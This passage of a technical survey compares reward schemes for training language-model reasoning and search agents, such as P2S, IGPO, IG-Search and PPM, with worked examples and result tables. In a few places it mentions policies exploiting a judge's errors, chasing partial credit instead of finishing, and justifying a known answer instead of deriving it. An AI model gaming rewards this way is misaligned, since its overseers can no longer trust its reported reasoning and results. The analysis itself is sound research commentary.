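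This filter tests whether the reasoning makes the answer probable, but not whether it is sound. If the problem is to count the multiples of 3 or 5 up to 100, a candidate that opens with "The answer is 47" and adds a few plausible lines could outscore a careful derivation.

### The Path Faithfulness Reward

The policy also writes ordinary chains without seeing the answer, and the trainer cuts each one into steps of equal length. After every step except the last, it measures how much the prefix raises the log-probability of the rest of the reference chain. Since the two chains may not line up, it tries every starting point in the reference chain and takes the largest rise:

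score of step k = maximum over t of [ ln p(reference chain from step t onwards, given prefix k) − ln p(same text, given masked prefix k) ]

Masking hides the policy's reasoning, so the subtraction removes credit for text that is easy to predict without that reasoning. The last step's score is the log-probability of the reference answer given the whole reasoning chain.

Suppose the reference chain for the counting problem has four lines: 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5, 6 numbers counted twice, and 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The policy has found the first two counts and added them to get 53. The log-probabilities below are invented.

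| Rest of the reference chain, starting at | Given the prefix | Given the masked prefix | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | −31 | −29 | −2 |
| Line 2 | −23 | −22 | −1 |
| Line 3 | −11 | −16 | +5 |
| Line 4 | −5 | −8 | +3 |

The policy's second step scores +5, whereas its step gain was −0.22 because it made 47 slightly less likely as an immediate answer.

Zhong and colleagues interpret the score as the information that the latest step adds, but that would require masking only the latest step. If the mask covers the whole prefix, as the formula suggests, an uninformative remark after a useful step scores about as well as the step itself. The score also doesn't depend on how far the policy has got, because matching an early part of the reference chain can score as high as matching a late part.

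This measurement takes much more compute than answer likelihood. A ten-step chain needs roughly 100 scoring passes, many of them over long stretches of text, while answer likelihood needs 11 short ones. The policy also has to generate the candidate reference chains.

### A fallback for questions that every chain fails

The trainer combines the step scores into a weighted average:

chain score = sum of (weight × step score) / sum of weights

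The weights rise along a sigmoid curve, so that early exploration counts for less. If the curve takes the step number directly, as the formula implies, the weights in a four-step chain run only from 0.73 to 0.98. The chain's reward is then

−1, if its format is wrong

the outcome reward, if any chain in the group is correct

the chain score, if every chain in the group fails

Tang and colleagues used JEPO as a fallback in the same way.

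The rule also avoids penalizing correct solutions that differ from the reference chain. A policy could count 33 multiples of 3, then the 14 multiples of 5 that are not multiples of 3, and reach 47 without counting anything twice. The reference chain's line about double counting would be improbable after this reasoning, but because the answer is correct, the whole group gets the outcome reward instead. Only chains with wrong answers can lose reward for differing from the reference. For example, a chain that miscounts the 14 as 13 and ends at 46 might score below one that follows the reference chain's opening and stops at 53.

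P2S gives every token in a chain the same credit, although Zhong and colleagues present it as process supervision. In their case study, one failed chain analyses the wrong dates, and its steps score 0.12 and 0.09. A step in another failed chain identifies the right entities and scores 0.87. They conclude that the method can reinforce correct steps within failed attempts, but it does this only by favouring the second chain as a whole, including the mistake that made it fail.

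### Results on reading and medical questions

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 10,000 questions each from DROP and MedicalQA, and tested it on 2,000 from each. DROP's questions are about Wikipedia passages and require operations such as arithmetic or sorting. MedicalQA's are open-ended and derived from medical exams. No answer was longer than 50 characters. The policy generated four chains per question. All the reinforcement learning runs below started from a supervised fine-tuned model. Accuracy is the average verdict of three judge models.

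| Method | DROP (%) | MedicalQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.5 | 21.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 64.6 | 21.3 |
| Outcome reward from word overlap with the answer | 68.4 | 22.4 |
| Outcome reward from a trained checker | 66.5 | 21.3 |
| VeriFree | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| DRO | 66.7 | 20.9 |
| RLPR | 67.6 | 22.9 |
| P2S | 70.7 | 24.3 |

P2S beat the word-overlap reward by 2.3 points on DROP and 1.9 on MedicalQA. With a 3-billion-parameter model, its lead on DROP was 2.9 points. Training with P2S also made responses longer, about 150 tokens instead of 60, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

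All the runs used a single random seed. Some of the judges' scores, such as 69.11%, can't be shares of 2,000 questions, so those scores may come from smaller samples. On MedicalQA, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored P2S above the untrained model, but the third judge, a small trained checker, scored it lower (25.9% against 27.0%).

The ablations on DROP show how much the result depends on details.

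| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full P2S | 70.7 |
| Outcome reward and step scores added together | 69.9 |
| No step scores | 68.4 |
| Step scores averaged with equal weights | 68.0 |
| Reference chain chosen at random from the candidates | 66.2 |

With a randomly chosen reference chain, P2S did worse than training without step scores. Comparing reasoning with a worked solution can therefore hurt performance if the solution is poor. Equal weights also removed the benefit, which is surprising if the sigmoid weights are nearly equal. Chance may account for part of these differences.

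The ablations don't include a version that falls back on the answer's likelihood alone. Because P2S already uses that likelihood to score the last step, it is unclear how much the reference chain adds. Zhong and colleagues also don't report how often the fallback applied. Their rule treats an outcome as either right or wrong, but they don't say how much word overlap counts as success.

### Solutions written with the answer in view

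A model that knows the answer may justify it instead of deriving it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how training on reasoning written with the answer in view affects a model. Qwen3-8B wrote one set of solutions to 935 mathematics problems after seeing only the problems, and another after also seeing the answers and a request for reasoning that arrives at them. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set.

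The copy trained on ordinary chains scored 95.1% on 500 MATH problems, almost the same as the original model's 95.2%. The copy trained on answer-conditioned chains scored 78.9%. On AIME problems, the first copy scored 71.7% and the second scored 44.4%. Scores did not clearly drop on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which require less derivation.

Most of the damage came from the request to reason towards the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the drop in the MATH score shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two more neutral instructions, it was about one point. The most harmful chains stated the answer within the first fifth of their reasoning. A copy of the model trained only on these chains scored 64.2%, but deleting the line that first stated the answer raised this to 88.8%.

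Lee and colleagues studied imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce the answer-conditioned chains token by token. During reinforcement learning with P2S, the policy instead learns from chains it wrote without seeing the answer, and the reference chain affects only their rewards. The policy therefore doesn't copy the reference chain's habits directly.

A rationalised reference chain could still distort those rewards. If the reference states 47 at the start and keeps repeating it, a sampled chain that contains 47 early will make the rest of the reference more probable, even if the sampled chain later drops it. P2S's filter doesn't remove such references and may even favour them. Zhong and colleagues didn't compare different instructions for writing the reference chains. Telling the policy to derive the answer before stating it would be an easy change to test.

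### Using the answer to weight tokens

*GeneralThinker*, from May 2026, also shows the policy the answer, but only to score chains that the policy has already written. It starts with one log-likelihood reward per chain. To vary the credit within the chain, the trainer runs the chain through the policy again with the answer in the prompt and gives each token a score:

token score = ln p_policy(token, given question, answer and earlier tokens) − ln p_original(token, given question and earlier tokens)

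Here p_original comes from a frozen copy of the model made before training. If both probabilities came from the same model, this score would equal the token's step gain by Bayes' rule, and a single extra pass would measure the gain of every token. Because the second term uses the frozen copy, the score also reflects how training has changed the policy.

The trainer normalises the scores within each chain, limits extreme values and converts them to weights between −1 and 1:

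advantage of a token = A + 0.1 × |A| × weight

A is the chain's advantage. If A is 1, each token gets between 0.9 and 1.1, so a weight can never turn a reward into a penalty.

The main experiment compared three rewards on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the same training data.

| Reward | Mathematics and science, average (%) | General knowledge and reasoning, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.8 | 31.2 |
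| Outcome | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Likelihood, equal credit for all tokens | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| GeneralThinker | 34.0 | 37.0 |

GeneralThinker beat the outcome reward by about 2.5 points in both groups. On the general tests, most of that gain came from the likelihood reward rather than the token weights. In mathematics and science, the result depends heavily on AMC23, a 40-question test on which GeneralThinker solved 12 questions and the outcome-trained model solved 9. Without AMC23, the lead falls to 1.7 points.

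On the general tests, the token weights helped only at a strength of 0.1, the value in the formula. Strengths of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4 gave general averages between 34.0% and 35.0%, below the 36.4% for equal credit. Strengths of 0 and 0.1 both did better than 0.05, which suggests that chance affects these scores. In mathematics and science, strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 also beat equal credit, but by less than a percentage point. Without the limits on the weights, training became unstable and the general average was 34.3%.

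### Crediting intermediate results

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, compare chains with a reference solution without using likelihoods. A language model first turns the solution into a list of intermediate results, called reasoning points, and records which points make others redundant. During training, a judge model reads the chain up to the end of each segment and decides which points the policy has reached:

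segment reward = points reached after the segment − points reached before it

The method, called PPM, treats a point as reached once the policy has reached the later points that depend on it. Reaching the final answer therefore earns credit for every point. In the counting problem, the points could be 33, 20, the 6 numbers counted twice, and 47. The solution that adds 33 and 14 reaches only the first and last directly, but the rule gives it the full 4. Otherwise it would earn 2, the same as a failed chain that finds 33 and 20 and stops at 53.

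A chain's rewards add up to the number of points reached by the end, and only a correct answer guarantees the maximum. Fu and colleagues use this to prove that PPM and the outcome reward have the same best policies, provided that some policy can always succeed. If none can, for instance because the token limit is too low, a policy may get more reward by collecting partial credit than by trying to finish.

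The paper also analyses the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio when a problem has n points and the policy reaches each one with probability p once it has reached those before it. With an outcome reward, the ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2), so at p = 0.8, going from 20 points to 40 reduces it about ninefold. When the whole chain is rewarded by the share of points reached, the same increase reduces the ratio by a factor of only about 1.4 under the paper's assumptions. Rewarding each segment separately usually does better still.

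They tested this with Qwen3-1.7B on synthetic word problems of adjustable length.

| Reward | 8 operations (%) | 16 operations (%) | 24 operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Outcome | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Likelihood of the reference solution | 82.8 | 12.6 | 9.8 |
| PPM, one reward per chain | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| PPM, one reward per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

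The likelihood reward here is a version of VeriFree that scores a whole written solution after the policy's reasoning, so it is the method in the table most similar to P2S. It was best on the shortest problems but added little on the longer ones. At 24 operations, rewarding each segment separately doubled the success rate, so assigning credit within the chain mattered here. PPM credits a segment for its own new points and not for later ones, so the rewards don't cancel to a single final score as they do in an undiscounted version of PACR.

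The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 382 mathematics problems that their base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The success rate stayed at 0.4% with the outcome reward, but rose to 0.6% with the likelihood of the reference solution and 3.5% with PPM. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts was 2.3% with the outcome reward, 4.0% with the reference likelihood and 14.8% with PPM. These scores are for the training problems, with a higher token limit than during training.

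On a less extreme set of problems, PPM's advantage was small. It scored 45.9% on held-out problems, compared with 44.1% for the outcome reward, but on AIME 2025 it scored 53.5%, below the outcome reward's 56.0%. PPM also relies on Gemini models to write the solutions, extract the points and judge the chains, whereas the outcome reward needs only the final answers.

One risk is following a reference solution too closely. In an ablation, Fu and colleagues gave credit only for points reached in the reference solution's order, and success on the 382 problems fell from 3.5% to 0.04%. P2S doesn't require an exact order, but it favours reasoning that the reference chain can continue from, so it may discourage other routes in a similar way.

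## Rewards for each search or tool call: IGPO and IG-Search

Dividing a written solution into steps is somewhat arbitrary. PACR and SWAP, for example, use different step lengths. An agent that uses tools has a more natural step, the turn, which is one action by the model (usually some reasoning and a search query) plus whatever the tool returns.

Answer likelihood also suits search because a single document can make the answer very probable by supplying a fact that the policy doesn't know and could seldom reach by further thinking. A mathematics problem, by contrast, already contains the information needed to solve it, so a large gain in answer likelihood may only reflect routine algebra. Once a search has found the missing fact, little reasoning is left, so the chance of answering correctly at once is close to the chance of eventual success. The two can still differ on multi-hop questions,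 which need facts from several documents. A search that finds the first fact may be essential and still leave the answer improbable.

### IGPO: one gain per turn

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, apply the step gain to turns and call it information gain. After each turn, their trainer appends a stock sentence saying that there is now enough information to answer, followed by the reference answer. It then averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. In an attempt with T turns, the last of which gives the answer, the rewards are

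reward of turn t = log-likelihood after turn t − log-likelihood after turn t − 1, for t < T

reward of turn T = 2 × shared words / (words in the policy's answer + words in the reference answer)

The second reward is F1, a word-overlap score. For example, "Count Leo Tolstoy" scores 0.8 against "Leo Tolstoy". An answer in the wrong format gets a fixed penalty instead.

The trainer normalises the gains over all turns of all attempts at the same question, and normalises the final rewards separately. Each turn's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from that turn onwards, without discounting. The advantage applies only to the text the policy wrote, not to the documents.

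One of the paper's examples asks when Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp's mother was born. The policy first looks up Augusta Marie (gain −0.39), then her parents (+0.45), then her mother's birth date (+0.78). The first search found the right person, and the answer may have become less likely only because the page gave her own dates instead of her mother's. Wang and colleagues, however, describe this search as a failure that IGPO rightly penalises. Adding the later gains brings the first search's total to +0.84 before normalisation.

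As in PACR without discounting, the intermediate likelihoods cancel in this sum. Let L be the log-likelihood after a given turn, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the group's gains. Then

advantage of turn t = [ L after the last search − L before turn t − (T − t) × m ] / s + normalised final reward

The likelihood before turn t acts as a baseline. On average, IGPO therefore rewards an attempt roughly for how likely the answer is when the searching ends, and subtracts m for each search. With m = 0.3, the first search above would lose 0.9 for three searches, more than the 0.84 it gained. If the average gain were negative, the policy would instead be rewarded for searching more.

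### Results against outcome rewards

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to use Google search, with up to ten turns per attempt and 16 attempts per question. The table gives average word-overlap scores on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Gains only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both (IGPO) | 48.9 | 60.2 |

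No other outcome-only algorithm tested on the larger model scored above 52.0. The smaller model benefited more, which fits the finding that a larger share of its groups had equal outcome rewards and so gave no training signal. Likelihood gains break these ties, but a single likelihood reward at the end of each attempt would too. The paper doesn't include that comparison, so its results don't show that measuring every turn is necessary.

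The choice of formula had a smaller effect. Using changes in plain probability and normalising all rewards together gave 58.7 on the larger model. Normalising the two kinds of reward separately raised this to 59.4, and switching to log probabilities raised it to 60.2.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the policies reached right answers through unsupported reasoning. They took questions that both IGPO and GRPO had answered correctly, removed the final answers from the attempts and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the remaining text. For the larger model, Gemini succeeded on 92.0% of IGPO's attempts and 89.0% of GRPO's. This suggests that IGPO's answers were slightly better supported, though an attempt would also pass if it stated the answer earlier in the text without support.

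IGPO did worse than GRPO on 3.6% of test questions. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to ambiguous training questions, such as "Who is the author of Childhood?". The reference answer is Leo Tolstoy, but the policy found a book of that title by Nathalie Sarraute, and the search that found it got a gain of −0.81. An outcome reward would also treat her name as wrong, but IGPO penalises the search as well.

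### IG-Search: comparing real documents with random ones

The answer may become more probable during a turn because of the documents or because the policy recalled something while writing its query. A before-and-after difference includes both effects. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates them by keeping the policy's reasoning and query and replacing only the documents and the policy's summary of them. The replacements come from searches for other questions in the same training batch.

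search gain = log-likelihood with the real documents − average log-likelihood with random documents

The average covers three random replacements. Earlier turns keep their real documents, so the gain measures what the latest search adds to the evidence already found.

In the paper's worked example, the question is "Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology?" and the answer is Maximilian Wundt. The policy searches twice. The last two columns compare the two ways of scoring a search.

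| Search query | Real documents | Random documents | Before-and-after difference | IG-Search gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| father of modern experimental psychology | −2.07 | −3.59 | starting value not given | 1.52 |
| Wilhelm Wundt father | −0.41 | −1.15 | 1.66 | 0.74 |

The log-likelihood rises by 1.66 during the second turn, from −2.07 to −0.41. With random documents it would still have risen by 0.92, to −1.15, presumably because the policy had already written that it was looking for Wilhelm Wundt's father. The remaining 0.74 depends on what the search returned. Rewarding the second search by the full before-and-after difference would give it more than twice that amount.

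The trainer adds this gain to an ordinary GRPO advantage, but only for the tokens of the query:

advantage of a query token = advantage of the attempt + 0.3 × search gain / number of tokens in the query

If the second query has five tokens, each token gets an extra 0.3 × 0.74 / 5 = 0.044. Dividing by the length stops the policy from getting more credit by writing longer queries.

IGPO subtracts only a baseline, whereas IG-Search subtracts a likelihood that depends on the query itself. If the policy writes a guess into its query, the guess raises both terms and adds little to the reward. Subtracting this likelihood therefore changes what the policy learns in a useful way.

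IG-Search doesn't solve the problem of preparatory searches. It rewards each query only for its own gain, so a search that finds a necessary first fact may get no reward, while the next search gets all of it. IGPO's sum would include the later gain in the first search's reward. In practice, though, first searches had the largest average gains. After training, the average gain on multi-hop questions was 0.91 for the first search, 0.68 for the second and 0.31 for the third.

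### Why the raw gain needed correcting

Random documents are a poor comparison when the policy can already answer the question without searching. In one example, a sensible query about when the Eiffel Tower was completed returned a page that mentioned both 1887 and 1889. The log-likelihood of the correct answer, 1889, was −0.42 with this page and −0.18 with random documents, so the query's gain was −0.24. Liang and colleagues filter out such cases by setting gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. They also multiply negative gains by 0.1 and compress gains above 3.

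The ablations used Qwen2.5-3B and measured exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer after minor clean-up, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Version | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| Full IG-Search | 43.0 |
| Large gains not compressed | 42.0 |
| Small gains kept | 41.6 |
| Gains applied to all tokens, not only queries | 41.3 |
| No division by query length | 40.8 |
| Negative gains at full strength | 39.1 |
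| Comparison with the least relevant results for the same query | 41.4 |
| Comparison with no documents | 40.3 |
| No search gains | 40.3 |

Full-strength penalties made the policy search less, from nearly twice per attempt to about once, and it scored lower than without any search gains. Comparing real documents with no documents removed the whole benefit. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in length between the two texts, which affects likelihoods regardless of content.

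None of these versions uses IGPO's before-and-after difference, so the ablations don't show how much accuracy the random comparison adds over that simpler measure, though the argument for it is sound.

### Benchmarks and cost of IG-Search

The closest baseline is AutoRefine, which uses the same setup without search gains. With a 3-billion-parameter model, IG-Search scored 43.0% and AutoRefine 40.5%. These are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.8 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The improvement was 3.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.1 at 7 billion and 2.3 at 14 billion.

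Scoring the answers took 15 seconds of a 251-second training step, which made training 6.4% slower. Every attempt failed on about 58% of questions at the start of training and on 10% by the end. The search gains still distinguished good queries from poor ones on these questions.

Comparisons with GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts, are less reliable because two papers report different scores for it on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions. Liang and colleagues report 64.1%, which puts IG-Search only 0.9 points ahead at 3 billion parameters. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists 28.8%, but identical GiGPO scores on the other six benchmarks. With that figure, IG-Search would lead by about 6 points.

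IGPO's 13-point lead over GiGPO at 7 billion parameters may be based on two different metrics. Wang and colleagues copied GiGPO's scores from earlier work, and Liang and colleagues list the same seven scores as exact match. If that label is right, IGPO was scored by word overlap and GiGPO by exact match, which is stricter.

Liang and colleagues also compare their 3-billion-parameter model's word-overlap score of 51.8 with IGPO's published score of 48.9. The two models used different search engines, training data and numbers of attempts, so the comparison doesn't settle which reward is better.

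### Comparing turns at the same position

Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, found a flaw in how IGPO normalises gains. First searches tend to have larger gains than later ones because the policy starts with no evidence. Suppose first searches gain 1.0 on average and second searches 0.2, for an overall mean of 0.6. A weak first search that gains 0.8 is then above the overall mean, and a strong second search that gains 0.4 is below it. A²TGPO compares each search only with searches at the same position in other attempts at the same question, so the weak first search is 0.2 below its average and the strong second search is 0.2 above.

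It also divides each sum of gains by the square root of the number of terms. Otherwise early turns, which add up more terms, would tend to get larger advantages than late ones. A third change concerns clipping, the limit on how far one update can move the policy. A²TGPO multiplies this limit by

clipping factor = 1 + 0.3 × (2 × sigmoid(normalised gain) − 1)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A turn one standard deviation above average gets a limit 14% wider than usual, and one equally far below gets a limit 14% narrower.

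Qwen3-4B averaged 46.0% exact match on four multi-hop benchmarks with GRPO and 44.9% with IGPO. Comparing turns by position raised IGPO's score to 46.3%, rescaling the sums raised it to 46.7%, and adjusting the clipping raised it to 48.1%. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint.

In this comparison, IGPO alone did not beat GRPO. The table shows how much its advantage over outcome rewards varies between research groups.

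| Experiment | Measure | Outcome reward | IGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Word overlap, seven benchmarks | 51.9 | 60.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Exact match, seven benchmarks | 38.4 | 41.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Exact match, four benchmarks | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Exact match, four benchmarks | 46.0 | 44.9 |

Chen and colleagues used the plain-probability formula with joint normalisation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, that version scored only 1.5 points below the best one, so the choice of version can't explain most of the difference. Google search, the word-overlap reward and longer attempts may all have helped IGPO in the original experiments.

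The estimates of added training time differ even more. Wang and colleagues score the answer after every turn in a single pass and report that this adds 0.02 seconds to each training step. Chen and colleagues say they used the same approach, but they measured 164 seconds for scoring in a 525-second step. Their policy's longest attempts became shorter, which saved time elsewhere, so the whole step took about 15 seconds longer than with GRPO.

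### Spending attempts where the answer looks likely

Zhang and colleagues use the answer's likelihood mainly to decide where to collect training data. Their method, IGRPO, builds a tree of partial attempts. After each round of searches, it chooses which ones to continue:

score = (answer likelihood + latest change in likelihood) / 2

chance of being continued = exp(γ × score) / sum of exp(γ × score) over all partial attempts

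Here the likelihood is on the probability scale, and γ sets how strongly the method favours attempts with higher scores. Suppose the likelihood was 0.2 before the latest search and is now 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in three partial attempts. Their scores are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. With γ = 1, their chances of being picked in each draw are 43%, 32% and 26%. With γ = 5, the first attempt's chance rises to 77%.

Complete attempts get an ordinary outcome reward, while those that stop early because there is nothing to continue get a reward based on their gains. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 39.9% exact match over seven benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for IGPO. With 7 billion parameters, it averaged 44.6%, compared with 41.7% for IGPO. Choosing at random (γ = 0) gave 35.5% on the smaller model, and combining random choice with IGPO's rewards gave 35.8%, so the selection rule seems to matter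 more than the tree. Setting γ to 5 gave worse results than setting it to 1 on most benchmarks, probably because the policy explored too few alternatives.

IGRPO's training steps took 20% longer than IGPO's, 443 seconds instead of 369. Giving IGPO six attempts per question instead of five adds roughly the same amount of time and makes the comparison fairer. This narrowed IGRPO's lead on the four multi-hop benchmarks from 3.2 points to 0.9.

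### Scoring documents with a frozen model

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) measures the answer's likelihood with a frozen copy of the original model, so that the scores don't drift as the policy changes. The frozen model's input includes the question and the documents read so far but not the policy's reasoning, so the policy can't raise the score by writing the answer there. *TIPS*, by Xie and colleagues, also scores turns with a separate teacher model. They report a relative improvement of 11.8% over PPO in average exact-match score with a 7-billion-parameter model.

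Dou's agent chose documents from a fixed collection to answer questions from HotpotQA. With outcome rewards alone, its word-overlap score reached 0.430 after 50 training steps and then fell to zero. By then, every attempt broke the required format and got the same penalty, so all the advantages were zero and the policy could not recover. With gains for each document, the score rose to 0.518 after 200 steps, but exact match peaked at 24.2% after 100 steps and then fell to 15.0%. Dou tested one 3-billion-parameter model with only two attempts per question, and ties are much more common in groups of two than in groups of 16.

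The gains over a whole attempt averaged 4.06 when the answer was correct, 2.10 when it was wrong and 2.97 when the format was invalid. Dou warns that easy questions may explain the correlation between gains and correct answers. If a document states the answer plainly, the gain is large and the policy usually answers correctly, whether or not it searched well. Zhang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues also found larger gains in successful attempts, which easy questions may also explain. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same question would remove the effect of difficulty.

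### A judge in place of the answer's probability

All these rewards need a written reference answer. The decision model that Fan and colleagues proposed in November 2026 doesn't need one, because a general-purpose model judges whether each step made progress. It can therefore score household tasks, where success means putting objects in the right places, so there is no answer whose probability a trainer could measure. On search tasks, such a judge could in principle credit a query that finds only the first of several necessary facts.

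As with a PRM, the policy may learn to exploit the judge's errors. Fan and colleagues reported an improvement on household tasks over plain GRPO, not over a likelihood reward, so their result doesn't show whether a judge or a likelihood reward assigns credit better. Testing that would require training the same search agent with each reward, using the same questions and computing budget.

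## Whether a rise in the answer's probability marks a good step

Training results alone can't show whether step gains, the changes in the log-probability of the reference answer, identify good steps. A policy can improve because the reward gives different scores to attempts that an outcome reward would score the same, even if it credits the wrong steps within them. A more direct check compares the gains with planted errors, human labels, or the results of having the model take a different step.

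### Training a second model to read the reasoning

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, made this kind of check about a year before PACR appeared. They fine-tuned a second language model, the supervisor, to predict the correct final answer from an unfinished chain. A step's information gain is the change in the supervisor's log-probability:

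information gain of step k = ln p(correct answer after step k) − ln p(correct answer after step k − 1)

This is the step gain, except that the probabilities come from a supervisor model trained for the purpose, not from the policy. With an ideal supervisor, the average gain over many problems equals the conditional mutual information, which measures how much a step reveals about the answer that the earlier text did not. Ton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, once a model reaches a necessary sub-task it never learned, neither that step nor any later one adds information about the correct answer.

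How much information a step adds depends on the ability of the supervisor reading it. A mathematics question already determines its answer, so a supervisor with unlimited ability would learn nothing about the answer from any step. The measured rise in the answer's probability shows how much a step helps a supervisor with limited ability.

In a synthetic test, each problem applied five transformations to a list of five integers, and the researchers planted errors in one transformation at a time. On attempts with wrong final answers, the gain stayed positive until the faulty step and then turned negative. In the hardest version, step 3 failed exactly when the result of step 2 fell in a certain set. An outcome reward model, which predicts from an unfinished chain whether the final answer will be correct, therefore predicts failure right after step 2. Completions in the style of Math-Shepherd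 fail from every starting point, because the model that finishes the solution makes the same error. Both baselines correctly predict that the attempt will fail, but neither locates the faulty step.

In the next test, Llama-3-8B computed 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y, for integers below 100,000. It got 3x right 80% of the time, 2y 98% and the sum 42%, and the average gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027. Ton and colleagues take the low gain for the sum as a sign that the addition goes wrong. But even a correct sum would produce little gain if the supervisor had learned to add the two products itself. The gains also don't follow accuracy in the first two steps, since 2y was right more often than 3x but had about a third of the gain.

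The researchers ran a more realistic test on GSM8K problems, using solutions written by GPT-4 in which every multiplication was wrong. They selected the solutions so that subtraction, though always correct, appeared only in those with wrong final answers. This pattern misled the outcome model, which gave solutions an average chance of success of 0.013 after a subtraction. Information gain averaged 1.06 for subtraction and 0.026 for multiplication.

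The table shows how well each method classified individual steps, in percent.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Faulty steps flagged | Sound steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, hardest version | Information gain | 96 | 98 | 6 |
| | Outcome model | 77 | 98 | 54 |
| | Completions | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 3x + 2y | Information gain | 76 | 51 | 2 |
| | Completions | 53 | 99 | 86 |
| GSM8K, faulty multiplication | Information gain | 72 | 95 | 62 |
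| | Outcome model | 58 | 100 | 100 |
| PRM800K | Information gain | 74 | 84 | 37 |
| | Outcome model | 69 | 55 | 18 |

Information gain had the highest accuracy in every test, but the researchers built the hardest synthetic version and the GSM8K test to expose a weakness of the baselines. Its accuracy was only 72% to 76% outside the synthetic test. It flagged 62% of the sound steps on GSM8K, even though the averages for subtraction and multiplication were far apart.

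PRM800K is the most informative test, because a model made the errors and people labelled them. The sample contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps. At the same rates, in a more ordinary set of 100 steps with 20 faulty, information gain would flag 17 faulty steps and 30 sound ones, while the outcome model would flag 11 faulty and 14 sound. Steps that people had marked as correct had an average gain of 0.168, compared with 0.058 for wrong steps and −0.011 for neutral ones. Rewarding every positive gain would therefore give some reward to the average wrong step. Choosing the cut-off for flagging also required some labelled steps, which a method meant to avoid labels wouldn't have.

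### Comparing the right answer with its rivals

A step can make the correct answer more probable and a wrong answer more probable still. Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, account for this by measuring the gap between the two. A model first writes many chains for a question, and a program sorts their final answers into correct and wrong ones. After each step, the method scores all of these answers:

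net information = ln p(most probable correct answer) − ln p(most probable wrong answer)

net information gain of step k = net information after step k − net information before any reasoning

Suppose the most likely wrong answer is always 53 in the problem of counting the multiples of 3 or 5 up to 100. The probabilities of 47 come from the earlier example, and the others are also invented.

| Prefix ends after | Probability of 47 | Probability of 53 | Plain gain since the question | Net gain since the question |
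|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.02 | 0.10 | | |
| Step 1: 33 multiples of 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.92 | +0.51 |
| Step 2: 20 multiples of 5, total 53 | 0.04 | 0.60 | +0.69 | −1.10 |
| Step 3: 6 numbers counted twice | 0.40 | 0.20 | +3.00 | +2.30 |
| Step 4: 53 − 6 = 47 | 0.90 | 0.03 | +3.81 | +5.01 |

After step 2, the correct answer is still more probable than at the start, so the plain gain is positive. The net gain is negative because 53 is now clearly the most probable answer. Taking the most probable correct answer also avoids penalising a chain for writing the answer differently from the dataset, as long as some sampled chain wrote it the same way.

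Both columns measure the change since the question, so they describe the whole prefix and not the latest step. An idle remark after step 3 would score about as well as step 3 itself.

A step is automatically labelled 1 if its net gain exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Royer and colleagues set separate thresholds for mathematics, Python and the database language SQL, choosing each so that the step labels best predicted whether the whole chain was correct. They left out the last step, which contains the answer.

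Labelling took 0.11 billion tokens, compared with 0.82 billion for OmegaPRM's binary search and 4.8 billion for Math-Shepherd's completions. The first figure excludes the tokens used to generate the chains that supply the candidate answers.

The researchers then trained PRMs with 8 billion parameters on 1.49 million labelled chains and used them to pick the best of several sampled solutions. The table shows how often the picks were correct, both on average over seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and medicine, and on physics problems unlike the training data. The last column gives the score for finding the first mistake on ProcessBench.

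| Selection method | Seven benchmarks (%) | Physics (%) | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52.2 | 11.5 | |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 48.0 | 10.0 | 41.1 |
| Model trained on outcomes | 62.1 | 10.4 | |
| PRM trained on plain gains | 60.3 | 13.7 | 70.1 |
| PRM trained on net gains | 62.3 | 14.7 | 73.2 |

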